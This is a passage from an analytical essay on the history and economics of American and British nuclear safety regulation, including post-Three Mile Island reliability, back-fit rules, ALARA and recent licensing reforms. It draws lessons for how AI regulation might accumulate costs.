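The other features include the time since the last refuelling and the length of the previous outage, because plants break down more often after major repairs. The model holds these features constant and compares each plant's risk in 1976–79 with its risk in 1980–85 and 1986–91.

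The average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49 percent lower in 1986–91. From 1976–79 to 1986–91, the risk fell significantly at 27 of the 47 plants and did not rise significantly at any of them. Over the same span, the highest risk at any plant fell from 2.13 times the 1976–79 average to 1.17 times that average.

Several things had changed at once. The NRC's action plan after the accident concentrated on preventing operators' mistakes by redesigning control rooms and increasing training. The agency also inspected plants more often, and in the late 1980s it kept several closed for years because it considered them unsafe. The utilities set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and by the end of 1980 every utility that ran or was building a reactor had joined. INPO's staff visited plants to evaluate them, accredited training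 programmes, and told each utility about failures at the others. The industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators for training operators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. Training staff grew eightfold in a decade, while the number of plants grew by two-thirds.

David and colleagues say their results cannot show how much of the improvement these efforts caused, but they give two reasons to think the efforts helped. Plants usually improve quickly when they are new and then level off, but these plants improved fastest in or near their second decade, when the new training and equipment would have begun to take effect. Risk also fell most at the plants with the worst records, where inspectors would have focused.

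The argument from timing is fairly good, but the second argument is weaker than it looks, because halving the risk at every plant would also produce the largest absolute falls at the riskiest ones. Some plants must also have looked bad in the late 1970s through bad luck, and would have improved without any help. David and colleagues reject this explanation because the plants with good records did not get worse, but an industry-wide improvement would have hidden any such decline. The main result still stands, because luck cannot explain why the average across all 47 plants fell by half.

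Dividing the credit between the NRC and INPO is harder still. INPO could criticize a utility but had no power to close its plant. It complained about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, according to Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The owner's senior managers lost their jobs only after the NRC ordered the plant to shut in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. Self-regulation seems to have worked partly because a government agency with stronger powers backed it.

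Utilities also had a financial reason to improve. In *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, Rust and Rothwell (1995) treat Three Mile Island as a natural experiment in stricter safety regulation, but they point out that state commissions also became less likely to let utilities recover operating costs. Breakdowns are also expensive in themselves. The 27 plants that improved significantly lost a combined 125 fewer days of operation a year to unplanned outages, saving about $48 million a year in replacement electricity. Some of the spending on safety may therefore not have been a compliance cost.

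Unplanned outages are also an imperfect measure of safety. In the late 1970s, the reactor with the lowest risk of them was Three Mile Island's first, the twin of the one that melted down. It had the same cooling-system valve flaw that contributed to the accident, but the flaw had not caused frequent breakdowns.

The choice of plants is a bigger limitation for the debate about construction costs. All 47 were in commercial operation before 1976, so none was built under the rules of the late 1970s and 1980s. Their improvement probably came mostly from training, maintenance and better instruments, which are cheap compared with concrete and steel. INPO's budget in 1985 was $44 million, while Shoreham alone cost billions. The study is good evidence that some of the safety effort after 1979 was worth the money, but it does not show that the expensive changes to half-built plants were.

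### The harm from plants that closed or never opened

Nuclear power can also save lives by replacing other fuels, and those lives should be counted when rules or public fear keep reactors from running. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's reactors shut down one by one, and 14 months later none was running. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised electricity prices, by as much as 38 percent in some regions and by much less in regions that had depended less on nuclear power. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these differences to estimate how much the higher prices reduced electricity use, and whether more people then died in cold weather.

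They estimated that higher prices caused about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities, which hold 28 percent of Japan's population. If people elsewhere in the country reacted the same way, the national total would be about 4,500. They attributed roughly 1,200 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima and cited a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation.

Regions differed in more than electricity prices. Some had more earthquake damage, and the government pressed some harder to save electricity, which could also have led people to heat their homes less. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution. It also measures the effects of a sudden shutdown, which are different from those of stricter rules. Japan could have subsidized winter electricity, and some closures were probably justified while engineers checked whether other reactors had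 Fukushima's weaknesses.

Makarin and colleagues estimate a far larger loss from reactors that were never built after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. They compared the growth in reactor numbers in 34 countries before and after the accident, and found that the average country added about 0.3 fewer reactors a year afterwards. Across all the countries, this comes to 389 reactors over 38 years. They then used satellite images from 2001 to 2020 to measure how much the air over the nearest city cleared when a nuclear plant opened. Using standard conversions from haze to fine particles, and from particles to life expectancy, they calculated that each extra plant would save about 816,000 years of life. Multiplying the two figures gives a worldwide loss of about 318 million years of life, 141 million of them in the United States.

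The paper is a preliminary draft, and Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take the total literally. They first assume that reactor numbers would have kept growing at their earlier pace. But American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors, and the number operating rose in the early 1980s only because builders were finishing old orders. The paper's estimate that Chernobyl prevented 173 American reactors is therefore hardly plausible. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* likewise treats the accident as only one of several causes of the decline.

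The second step has a less obvious problem. The satellite comparison measures the effect of opening a plant, but the calculation multiplies this effect by a number of reactors. Because many plants have two or more reactors, this alone could make the total about twice too high. Makarin and colleagues also subtract nothing for accidents the missing reactors might have had, because they could not quantify those accidents.

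The loss could still be very large, since even one-hundredth of the estimate would be about 3 million years of life. By comparison, the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected governments, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the people exposed to the most radiation. At 30 years of life per death, that is 120,000 years. Projections for all of Europe are several times higher, but most would still give a total below 3 million years.

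However, the paper doesn't blame safety rules for most of this. It argues that companies and unions with an interest in fossil fuels took advantage of public fear. In the United States, donations from fossil-fuel companies were associated with more anti-nuclear votes in Congress only after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began to give many more speeches against nuclear power. If this is right, one badly run reactor did enormous damage to the industry everywhere, which is a reason both to have rules that prevent accidents and to avoid overreacting to accidents.

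Blocking new reactors may also have made the existing ones riskier. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that construction delays in democracies led utilities to keep older, less safe plants running for longer. The 2024 draft supports this with data showing that past incidents were more frequent at older reactors. Age isn't the only factor, since David and colleagues found that the reactors with the fewest unplanned outages were often small, early ones. But rules that are much stricter for new plants than for old ones can raise total risk if they keep the old ones in service.

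### A limit on back-fits

The NRC's main attempt to control late changes is its back-fit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations. The AEC had adopted a weak version in 1970, and the NRC replaced it with a much stricter one in 1985. Before ordering a back-fit, the agency now has to show that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public, and that this increase justifies the cost to the plant, including the cost of any shutdown or construction delay.

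A simplified version of the calculation is:

benefit = (reduction in the yearly chance of an accident) × (years of operation left) × (radiation dose to the public in an accident) × (dollar value of avoiding each unit of dose)

Suppose a change would reduce the yearly chance of a severe accident by 1 in 100,000 at a plant with 30 years left to run. Suppose also that an accident would give the surrounding population a combined dose of a million person-rem (one person-rem is one rem of radiation to one person). The NRC's recent guidance values each person-rem avoided at about $5,200, so the benefit is about $1.6 million, before adding property damage or discounting future years. A $15 million change would fail this cost-benefit test by a wide margin, even though it might prevent a disaster.

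The agency can skip this analysis in three situations: when a plant does not comply with its licence or existing rules, when a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, and when the NRC redefines what counts as adequate. The second and third exceptions took their present form because of a lawsuit against the 1985 rule by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987).

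The judges held that the Atomic Energy Act creates two levels of safety. The NRC must first ensure adequate protection, whatever it costs. It may then require additional protection, and it may consider costs only at this second level. The 1985 rule was so vague that the agency could have used it to consider costs at the first level too. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to make the distinction clear, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989.

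No statute says how much protection is adequate, so the NRC can avoid the cost test by deciding that a measure is necessary for adequate protection. It did this in 2012, after the Fukushima accident, when the commissioners ordered every plant to prepare portable pumps and generators for a long loss of power. The staff then proposed filtered vents for about 30 reactors with small containments, and the cost test applied to this proposal. A filtered vent lets out pressure during an accident but traps most of the radioactive material, and several European countries require them. The staff estimated that the vents would cost roughly $15 million a reactor and admitted that the benefits they could quantify did not cover this, but recommended the filters anyway as an extra layer of defence. The commissioners required stronger vents without filters, and in 2015 they dropped the idea of requiring filters.

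So the rule sometimes stops the NRC from adding requirements. Whether it stops the right ones depends on estimates of very small probabilities, which the *Reactor Safety Study* shows are uncertain. Nobody can say how much the rule would have saved during the construction boom, because by 1988 builders had finished most of the plants hurt by back-fits, and only a handful of American reactors have gone into construction since. The rule protects companies that already hold a permit or licence, but not those still applying for one, so it could not spare Vogtle the redesign that followed the aircraft rule of 2009.

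### One licence instead of two

In 1989 the NRC tried to remove another cause of late changes by offering a combined licence, which authorises construction and operation in one decision. Congress confirmed this in 1992. A supplier can first have its design certified, and a utility can have a site approved separately. The combined licence then lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. When construction ends, the NRC checks that the plant has passed, and opponents can demand a new hearing only if they have evidence that it hasn't. Under the old system, a full dispute could come after the utility had spent billions, as at Shoreham.

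Vogtle was the first project to use the new licence from start to finish. Its owners applied in 2008 and received their licence in February 2012. The NRC allowed them to load fuel into Unit 3 in August 2022 and into Unit 4 a year later, and no hearing held up either decision, as the reform's designers had intended.

It did not make the plant cheap, and in some ways it made construction less flexible. Certification turned many design details into legal commitments, so a builder who wanted to change one had to ask the NRC to amend the licence. In 2012 inspectors found that the steel reinforcement in Unit 3's foundation did not match the certified design. The owners had to obtain an amendment before pouring the concrete, which took until March 2013. Well over a hundred further amendments followed. The NRC reduced the delay by letting crews continue at the owners' risk while it reviewed some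 requests, but a more complete design would have made many of the requests unnecessary.

Other problems were unrelated to the form of the licence. In 2021 inspectors found that crews had run safety-related electrical cables too close to other cables, and the owners had to redo the work. Any licensing system that checks cables would have caught this, and fixing it would have cost just as much.

The projects that utilities never finished are even better evidence of the limits of licensing reform. The NRC issued combined licences for 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018. Utilities completed two of them, both at Vogtle, abandoned two in South Carolina during construction, and never properly began the other ten. Those companies already had permission to build and operate, but they lacked a good reason to go ahead because natural gas was cheap, electricity demand was flat, and the overruns at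 Vogtle had frightened investors. The combined licence removed a risk that was not the main one utilities faced in the 2010s.

### Cheaper reviews and fixed deadlines

Federal law makes the NRC recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. A firm that applies for a licence pays for every hour the staff spend on its application, including hours spent on questions no one has asked before. Critics say this puts new designs at a disadvantage and gives the agency no reason to hurry.

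Makarin and colleagues repeat an exaggerated estimate of the fees. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, estimated that regulation costs an average nuclear plant around $60 million a year, including $22 million in NRC fees. The United States had about 60 plants at the time, so fees at that level would have brought in $1.3 billion, more than the NRC's whole budget. More than half of the $60 million is "regulatory liabilities", which in utility accounts usually means money the company owes its customers.

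The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 with support from both parties, cut the hourly rate the NRC charges companies applying to build advanced reactors. The NRC's fee rule for 2025 set it at $148, against a standard rate of $318. On a review that takes 50,000 hours, the lower rate would save the applicant about $8.5 million. That is a lot for a start-up with no revenue, but only about 0.05 percent of the cost of a large reactor at Vogtle's prices. The act also set a 25-month limit for deciding on some new reactors at existing nuclear sites, and told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should be efficient and not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

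President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. It required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, cap the fees for each review, and set strict limits on when it could demand design changes after construction had begun. It also required the agency to reconsider its basic assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, carries a risk proportional to its size. The agency had until November 2026 to finish revising its regulations.

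The NRC completed its first major reactor rule under the order in October 2026. The rule lets companies support an application with test results from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorized. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet the NRC's own requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial one. In its official text, the NRC describes using these results as an additional way to show that a design is safe.

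In November the NRC narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts who review reactor designs. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on questions significant to safety, including those about "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The NRC issued the change as a direct final rule, which normally takes effect without an earlier proposal unless someone raises a serious objection.

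The largest changes were proposed late in the period that the order allowed. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) covers a 553-page plan from the summer that may be the most important change to reactor licensing in a generation. In September the agency proposed a second package that, according to Newsroom America, would remove requirements the agency considers outdated and give existing plants and new applicants more flexibility based on risk. None of these reforms has yet produced a finished reactor, so there is no evidence of their effect on construction costs. Faster decisions could reduce interest and uncertainty, but builders would still need trained welders and complete designs from suppliers.

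Britain is considering similar changes. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, made 47 recommendations in November 2025. It objected to overlapping regulators and a culture that puts process ahead of results, and proposed a single commission that could make final decisions. It also wanted clearer rules on when companies could stop reducing a risk. British law requires them to continue until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so they may have to spend considerably more than a safety improvement is worth. The NRC's back-fit rule does not weight the comparison toward safety in this way once a plant provides adequate protection.

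In its best-known example, which is unrelated to radiation, the taskforce criticized spending of about £700 million on measures to protect fish at Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in Somerset. Conservation groups dispute the figure, saying it includes parts of the cooling system that the plant would need anyway.

### Objections to the recent changes

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue against the new American policy in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. They argue that governments are using AI companies' demand for electricity as a reason to weaken standards that engineers developed over decades. A fixed deadline pressures reviewers to approve a design before they understand it, especially when that type of reactor has little operating history. They also object to political control over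 an agency that should be free to refuse a licence. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

The AEC's history is a reason to take the point about independence seriously. Congress broke up the agency in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated the industry, and many people no longer trusted its judgement on safety. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the executive order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

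The critics' case is weaker on some of the individual rules. The October rule still makes the applicant responsible for proving that a commercial reactor is safe, and repeating a good test just because a different department ran it makes little sense. However, staff with a deadline may accept such results without checking how far they apply. An agency can also shorten reviews without making them worse, by hiring more people or dropping questions that do not affect safety. No study has measured whether the changes have increased risk, and one is unlikely to do so soon because accidents are so rare.

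The change to the advisory committee is harder to defend. The accident at Three Mile Island began with ordinary equipment, rather than the unfamiliar designs that experts with limited time should presumably focus on. A relief valve stuck open and the operators misread their instruments. Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the operators there recognized the problem in time. An engineer who had studied that event tried to warn the reactor's manufacturer, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

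## Theories of why safety rules accumulate

American reactor rules multiplied in the 1970s. Some people blame the incentives of regulators and companies, while others think the rules grew because reactors were more dangerous than anyone had first realized. Each explanation depends on certain conditions, and an AI regulator would meet only some of them.

### Blame for accidents, but not for lost benefits

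A cautious official will insist on an extra safety feature for a reactor even when the public would be better off without it. If the official approves the reactor without the feature and the reactor fails, an inquiry will trace the approval to the official. If the official insists on the feature and the company abandons the project, nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from the reactor.

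Fingleton (2025), the head of Britain's nuclear taskforce, puts regulators' incentives first among the causes of high nuclear costs there. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, he writes that the system "punishes failure but cannot reward success". By his figures, one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year, but regulators can't take that into account in individual decisions. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation* recommends that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) learn more about the costs its decisions impose.

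For safety requirements to accumulate, companies also have to accept them. Fingleton reports that companies in Britain rarely challenge the ONR, because adding equipment seems easier than arguing and many face little competition. One company told the taskforce that it had avoided modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would dislike the idea, but the regulator said nobody had asked about it. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue over earthquake protection for a new building, it saved about £94 million and nine months. The taskforce's job was to speed up construction, so these examples may not be typical.

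The NRC has turned down stricter rules several times, which suggests that fear of blame is not decisive. In 1991 it declined to follow the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which was cutting its recommended radiation limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2. In 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff proposal to start work on a lower limit, and in 2016 the agency abandoned the whole revision. However, small doses do not cause disasters that end careers, so officials may behave differently when the risk is a meltdown.

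An AI agency that approves models before release would be exposed to the same kind of blame, because it would have approved any model that later did serious harm. An agency that only receives reports would be less exposed. AI developers are also more likely than British reactor operators to resist, since they compete with each other and a delay can lose them customers.

### Rules that follow accidents and then stay

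An accident such as Three Mile Island gives politicians a reason to act quickly, but no comparable event occurs when a rule stops being useful. McLaughlin and Williams (2014), in *The Consequences of Regulatory Accumulation and a Proposed Solution*, say that the United States has no working, systematic process for finding obsolete rules. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation*, federal agencies add thousands of rules each year and seldom remove old ones. Both sources describe federal regulation in general, so the nuclear industry may have had an expensive version of a common problem.

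This theory predicts bursts of new rules after accidents and very little removal in between. The recent reforms count against the second prediction. The United States has started to loosen its nuclear rules, and the UK Government has accepted all of the taskforce's recommendations in principle. A strong desire for more electricity was enough to prompt both changes without an accident. But the American reforms came more than four decades after utilities stopped ordering reactors. If rules loosen only after an industry has collapsed, reform comes too late to prevent most of the damage.

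Standards can also rise without an accident, when good performance becomes the new minimum. In 2006 the ONR lowered the targets for radiation doses in its guidance because average doses in the industry had fallen, though it acknowledged that its estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. Stricter standards in one country can also put pressure on others. A reader's comment at Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, quotes a 1992 paper in which Gordon MacKerron argued that once the United States had tightened its standards, other countries found it hard to defend weaker ones.

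An AI law would create this kind of ratchet if it required developers to follow the industry's best practice, because a test that one company adopted voluntarily would become mandatory for all developers. Companies might then hesitate to try new safeguards. Requirements that tightened whenever the leading developers improved their practices, without new evidence of harm, would be a sign of this ratchet.

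### Established firms and new entrants

A rule with a high fixed cost hurts a start-up more than a large company, so large companies may support it. Jack Devanney, who founded the molten salt reactor developer ThorCon, argues in *ALARA* that established nuclear firms came to support strict regulation because it protected them from cheaper rivals. C3 News Magazine repeats his example of tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen. Molten salt reactors emit 60 times as much tritium as ordinary reactors, and the radiation standard forces designers to add an expensive extra loop.

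That is evidence that new firms face a burden, but not that established firms asked for it. Better evidence would be large companies lobbying for stricter rules or opposing attempts to relax them. The known cases mostly suggest the opposite. By Devanney's own account, the industry objected when the AEC proposed the radiation standard in 1971. When the NRC asked for comments on revising its radiation rules in 2014, most of the 90 individual comments and roughly 3,000 form letters were unsupportive. Many commenters doubted that the safety benefits would justify the costs. The theory also explains the 1970s poorly, since rising costs hurt the established firms.

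This theory could apply to AI if a law treats every developer equally, because the largest developers can most easily pay for lawyers and testing. A law that covers only the largest developers would instead burden them and spare their smaller competitors. Support for licensing from the largest companies would be suspicious if they also opposed any exemption for small firms.

### As low as reasonably achievable

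American nuclear plants have to keep radiation doses below fixed limits. They also have to keep them "as low as is reasonably achievable" beneath those limits, a standard known as ALARA. Regulators usually justify it with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to dose, however small:

added lifetime risk of fatal cancer = 5% × dose in sieverts

One sievert is 100 rem. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. Under the linear model, that would add a risk of about 1 in 7,400. Studies of atomic bomb survivors and other groups support the model down to about 100 millisieverts. Below that, any effect is too small to detect reliably, because about a fifth of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. Some critics think the body completely repairs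 the damage from small doses. The NRC reviewed the evidence in 2026 and kept the linear model because it found no accepted alternative.

The model gives no dose at which safety work should obviously stop. British regulators, for example, treat a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable. At a 5 percent risk of death per sievert, that implies a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people near a plant, less than one-hundredth of the dose they receive anyway.

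Devanney argues that regulators treat a safety measure as "achievable" if the plant could pay for it and still compete with other sources of electricity. If an engineer finds a cheaper design, the regulator can demand more safety measures, so the saving disappears and nobody has a reason to look for another. In *There are only tradeoffs, part 2*, he adds that the regulator stops at what plants can pay while remaining competitive because it needs some applicants to stay in business.

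For example, a hypothetical plant produces 7 million megawatt-hours a year at $50 each, while its competitors charge $60. That gives it a cost advantage of $70 million a year. Its workers and neighbours receive a combined dose of 100 person-rem a year. Each safety measure halves the remaining dose but costs four times as much as the one before.

| Measure | Yearly dose, before and after (person-rem) | Yearly cost | Cost per person-rem avoided |
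|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 → 50 | $0.2 million | $4,000 |
| 2 | 50 → 25 | $0.8 million | $32,000 |
| 3 | 25 → 12.5 | $3.2 million | $256,000 |
| 4 | 12.5 → 6.25 | $12.8 million | $2.0 million |
| 5 | 6.25 → 3.1 | $51.2 million | $16.4 million |

The five measures cost $68.2 million a year and use up nearly all of the plant's advantage. Even if the linear model is exactly right, the last four together prevent about one fatal cancer every 43 years, at a cost of $2.9 billion.

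In *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it*, Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026) reply that "reasonably" already requires comparing costs and benefits. The NRC can use the same $5,200 per person-rem that it applies to backfits, which it calculates by multiplying the value of a life by the risk of a fatal cancer. At that price, the first measure is worth $260,000 and costs $200,000, so the plant should adopt it. The second is worth $130,000 and costs $800,000, so the plant should reject it. The plant would then keep $69.8 million of its advantage.

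This calculation assumes that every dose carries some risk, yet it justifies only one measure. The linear model therefore causes a ratchet only if people ignore the price. Epstein's *To unleash nuclear, the NRC must reject LNT, not just ALARA* argues that the agency should abandon the model as well as ALARA, but with a proper cost test, a different model would only change the price.

In practice, people seem to have ignored the price. The NRC defended ALARA in 2021 as a duty to make reasonable efforts, but in its 2026 proposal it says that the industry's benchmarks for spending to avoid a dose are generally well above the agency's price. It blames vague requirements and the threat of enforcement. The executive order of May 2025 had directed the agency to reconsider the standard, so its change of mind was not entirely independent. But Joslin and colleagues, who want to keep ALARA, also accept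 that it has drifted towards "as low as possible".

In one British example of this drift, the developer of a Japanese reactor design added expensive air filters during the ONR's review. The filters reduced radiation exposure by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. A passenger on a transatlantic flight receives about 800 times as much radiation as the filters prevented. In *ALARA in action the ABWR vents*, Devanney presents the filters as something the regulator demanded, while Fingleton cites them as an example of companies adding equipment to avoid an argument.

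Devanney's larger claim, that ALARA uses up any cost advantage, is much harder to defend. The NRC estimates that its whole proposal, including the end of ALARA, would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, or at most about $100,000 per reactor. Epstein says developers spend tens to hundreds of millions of dollars per plant on unnecessary features. The NRC's figure may miss savings in new designs, but most of the expensive changes of the 1970s were meant to prevent accidents, not to reduce everyday doses. ALARA could explain those changes only if regulators took the same approach to accidents.

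The timing also fits the claim poorly. Cancellations already exceeded new orders in 1975, when by Devanney's account fossil fuel was still getting more expensive. A regulator that needed applicants should have relaxed its rules. Devanney suggests that politicians in South Korea and China can restrain the regulator, and that costs there might have been even lower without ALARA. That may be true, but it makes his theory compatible with both rising and falling costs. A fairer test would be a country where an independent regulator applied ALARA for decades, because falling costs there would contradict his theory.

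AI has no equivalent of the person-rem. A developer can report how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but nobody can reliably convert that rate into expected deaths. A rule that AI risk must be as low as reasonably achievable would therefore have no agreed stopping point, and a profitable developer could afford many extra tests. However, regulators could restrict tiny radiation doses only because instruments can measure them. Without comparable measurements, an AI regulator might ask for more paperwork instead. Devanney's theory would gain support if testing requirements grew with developers' revenues and not with what their models could do.

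### Growth for good reasons

Rules may also accumulate because engineers discover real hazards, as they did after the Browns Ferry fire. In that case, each important rule should follow new evidence of danger, but Britain's 2006 dose targets did not. The extra costs Cohen traced to objectors also count against the theory, because they came without major changes to the plants' design. Those costs seem to have come from delay rather than newly discovered hazards, though her comparison of individual cases could miss changes that the regulator later required at every plant.

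Some opponents of nuclear power may have wanted delay for its own sake. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) leaves open whether the NRC's incentives or a deliberate strategy by activists produced the stricter rules, because answering this would require knowing individual officials' motives. Activists could use the same strategy against AI if developers needed permits and the public could contest them at hearings.

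AI clearly meets the condition for hazard discovery, because new models can do things that nobody has tested. Some growth in the rules would then be a sign that regulators were paying attention.

Nuclear safety rules may also have accumulated because American utilities ordered much larger reactors before they had much experience with smaller ones, so regulators had to deal with unfamiliar problems during construction. If so, larger designs should attract more new requirements than small ones of the same age, and the rules should stabilize when designs stop growing. The French program offers some support, since its costs rose as its reactors got larger, even without an independent safety regulator. AI developers also scale up quickly, but they can learn from millions of uses of a model within days, whereas a reactor takes years to build and decades to wear out.

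The early rules may have been too weak, since the AEC was promoting the industry it regulated. Nordhaus disputes this in his Breakthrough Institute essay. He points out that Three Mile Island lacked the safety systems that regulators later required, yet the accident gave 2 million people an average dose of only about 2 millirem. By the linear model, that exposure would eventually cause about two deaths. This is good evidence that the containment worked, but one accident is not enough to estimate how often a containment would fail.

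If regulators were catching up with known risks, the rules should have grown quickly and then levelled off. The text of the NRC's radiation standards fits this pattern, because the agency has not revised it significantly since 1991. But practice under that text kept getting stricter, which fits the ratchet theory better. Both theories predict a rising number of AI rules in the first years, because AI regulation started from almost nothing. What happens after the rules cover the main known risks will be more informative.

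### Capture and erosion

Regulators also face pressure to relax rules. An agency may depend on companies for information and money, and its staff may hope to work for them later. If the agency starts to serve the industry instead of the public, economists call this *capture*. The ONR recovers about 95 percent of its costs from the organizations it regulates, which gives it a reason to keep them in business. Politicians can weaken rules too. Devanney describes sharp reversals in South Korean regulation when an anti-nuclear president took office in 2017 and a pro-nuclear one in 2022.

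Erosion is likely when rules loosen without new evidence that the risk is smaller. The Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, citing economic and operational burdens among its reasons. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the NRC's proposal would keep the dose limits and require stronger precautions as doses approach them. NRC chairman Ho Nieh says this removes ambiguity without lowering the standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists disagrees in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*.

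Recent research gives the critics some support. It suggests that radiation can damage the lens of the eye at lower doses than experts had thought, and an American expert council recommended cutting the yearly limit for the eye from 15 rem to 5. The NRC called the findings preliminary and left the limit alone. Its proposal cites global competition in artificial intelligence as a reason for urgency. However, removing a precaution that did almost nothing is a correction rather than an erosion of safety. Dose records should eventually help settle this by showing whether workers receive more radiation under the new rules.

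The conditions for regulatory capture are probably stronger in AI than in nuclear power. A few rich companies employ many of the experts and hold most of the evidence about their own models, and governments want these companies to beat foreign rivals. If a regulator dropped a useful testing requirement under that pressure, it would have no equivalent of the radiation dose records kept in nuclear power to help it detect the mistake.

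## How the costs of building AI differ from the costs of building reactors

AI developers do not pour concrete, but they could still face the kind of cost growth that hurt nuclear power. Indirect costs caused most of the cost increase at American reactors between 1976 and 1987, and labour makes up 80 percent of such costs, according to an OECD study that IFP cites. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen et al., 2026) quotes the compilers of the federal cost database, who blamed most of the increase on work to meet "accountability type requirements". This work included design reviews, written procedures, inspections and testing, all of which a software company can have too.

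### Rework, idle crews and lost skills

Forsyth and colleagues modelled two versions of a 1,144-megawatt plant entering service in 1987. The well-run version cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months to build, while the typical version cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. In their model, rework caused 48 percent of the extra cost, slow work on site 30 percent, interest 18 percent and late deliveries 4 percent.

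The model attributes 22 percent of the extra cost to the regulator, but only by assuming that the regulator caused all the rework due to incomplete designs. Builders often chose to start before their designs were finished, so that share seems too high. But the comparison also leaves out the cost of any rule that made both versions more expensive. The model is more useful as a list of problems to look for in AI than as an estimate of how much regulation added to costs.

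Rework usually costs much less in software than in reactor construction. A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of data, which takes most of the computing power, and then trains it further to shape its behaviour. The developer can also add filters that block dangerous requests. If a new rule requires a model to refuse certain questions, the developer can often comply by adjusting the later training or the filters, without repeating the expensive first stage.

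AI has no close counterpart to the falling productivity at reactor construction sites. Researchers may have to wait for approvals, but their chips can work on other models in the meantime. The hardware is also getting more useful. In *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

AI companies release new models often enough to keep their staff in practice, so lost skills are not currently a problem for them. Vogtle's builders, by contrast, had to train roughly 30,000 workers who had never built a reactor, according to Pielke, and the plant's suppliers had to relearn how to make parts to nuclear standards. A pause of several years in AI development could cause a similar loss of skills, since the people who know how to train and test the largest models might take other jobs.

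### Buyers, designs and substitutes

Utilities could often pass the cost of a reactor on to customers who had no other supplier, and many contractors worked for cost plus a fee. Forsyth and colleagues use hypothetical contracts to show how this affects incentives. Under a cost-plus contract, the contractor earns an 8 percent margin however far costs overrun. Under a fixed-price contract, it earns 8 percent if costs overrun by 30 percent but loses 12 percent if they overrun by 60 percent.

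An AI developer is closer to the fixed-price supplier. It advertises a price, and customers can switch to a rival if the price goes up, so it has a stronger reason than a utility does to look for a cheap way to meet a rule, or to oppose the rule. Investors willing to fund losses may weaken this incentive for a while.

AI is in one respect far more standardized than American reactors were, because a developer can copy a model exactly and serve millions of customers with the copies. A single safety review can cover all of them. But the developer may replace the model within months, whereas a utility can build the same reactor design for decades.

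Nuclear power also lost customers to cheaper substitutes. Pielke reports that new gas plants cost $898 per kilowatt in 2023 and could be running within two or three years of the decision to build. In AI, the substitute for the newest model is usually an older or smaller one. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the most capable models. (Anyone can download an open model and run it.)

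Good substitutes reduce the harm from an expensive rule because people can still get most of what they wanted, but substitutes can also undermine the rule. Pielke argues that gas plants benefited from much lighter federal regulation than reactors. Similarly, if AI rules cover only the largest developers, customers may switch to models with fewer safeguards, even if those models can do most of the same dangerous things.

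### What a delay costs

Pielke calculates that each extra year of review before construction adds about $700 million to the cost of a $10 billion nuclear plant, at 7 percent interest. For a 2.2-gigawatt plant, that is roughly $320 per kilowatt.

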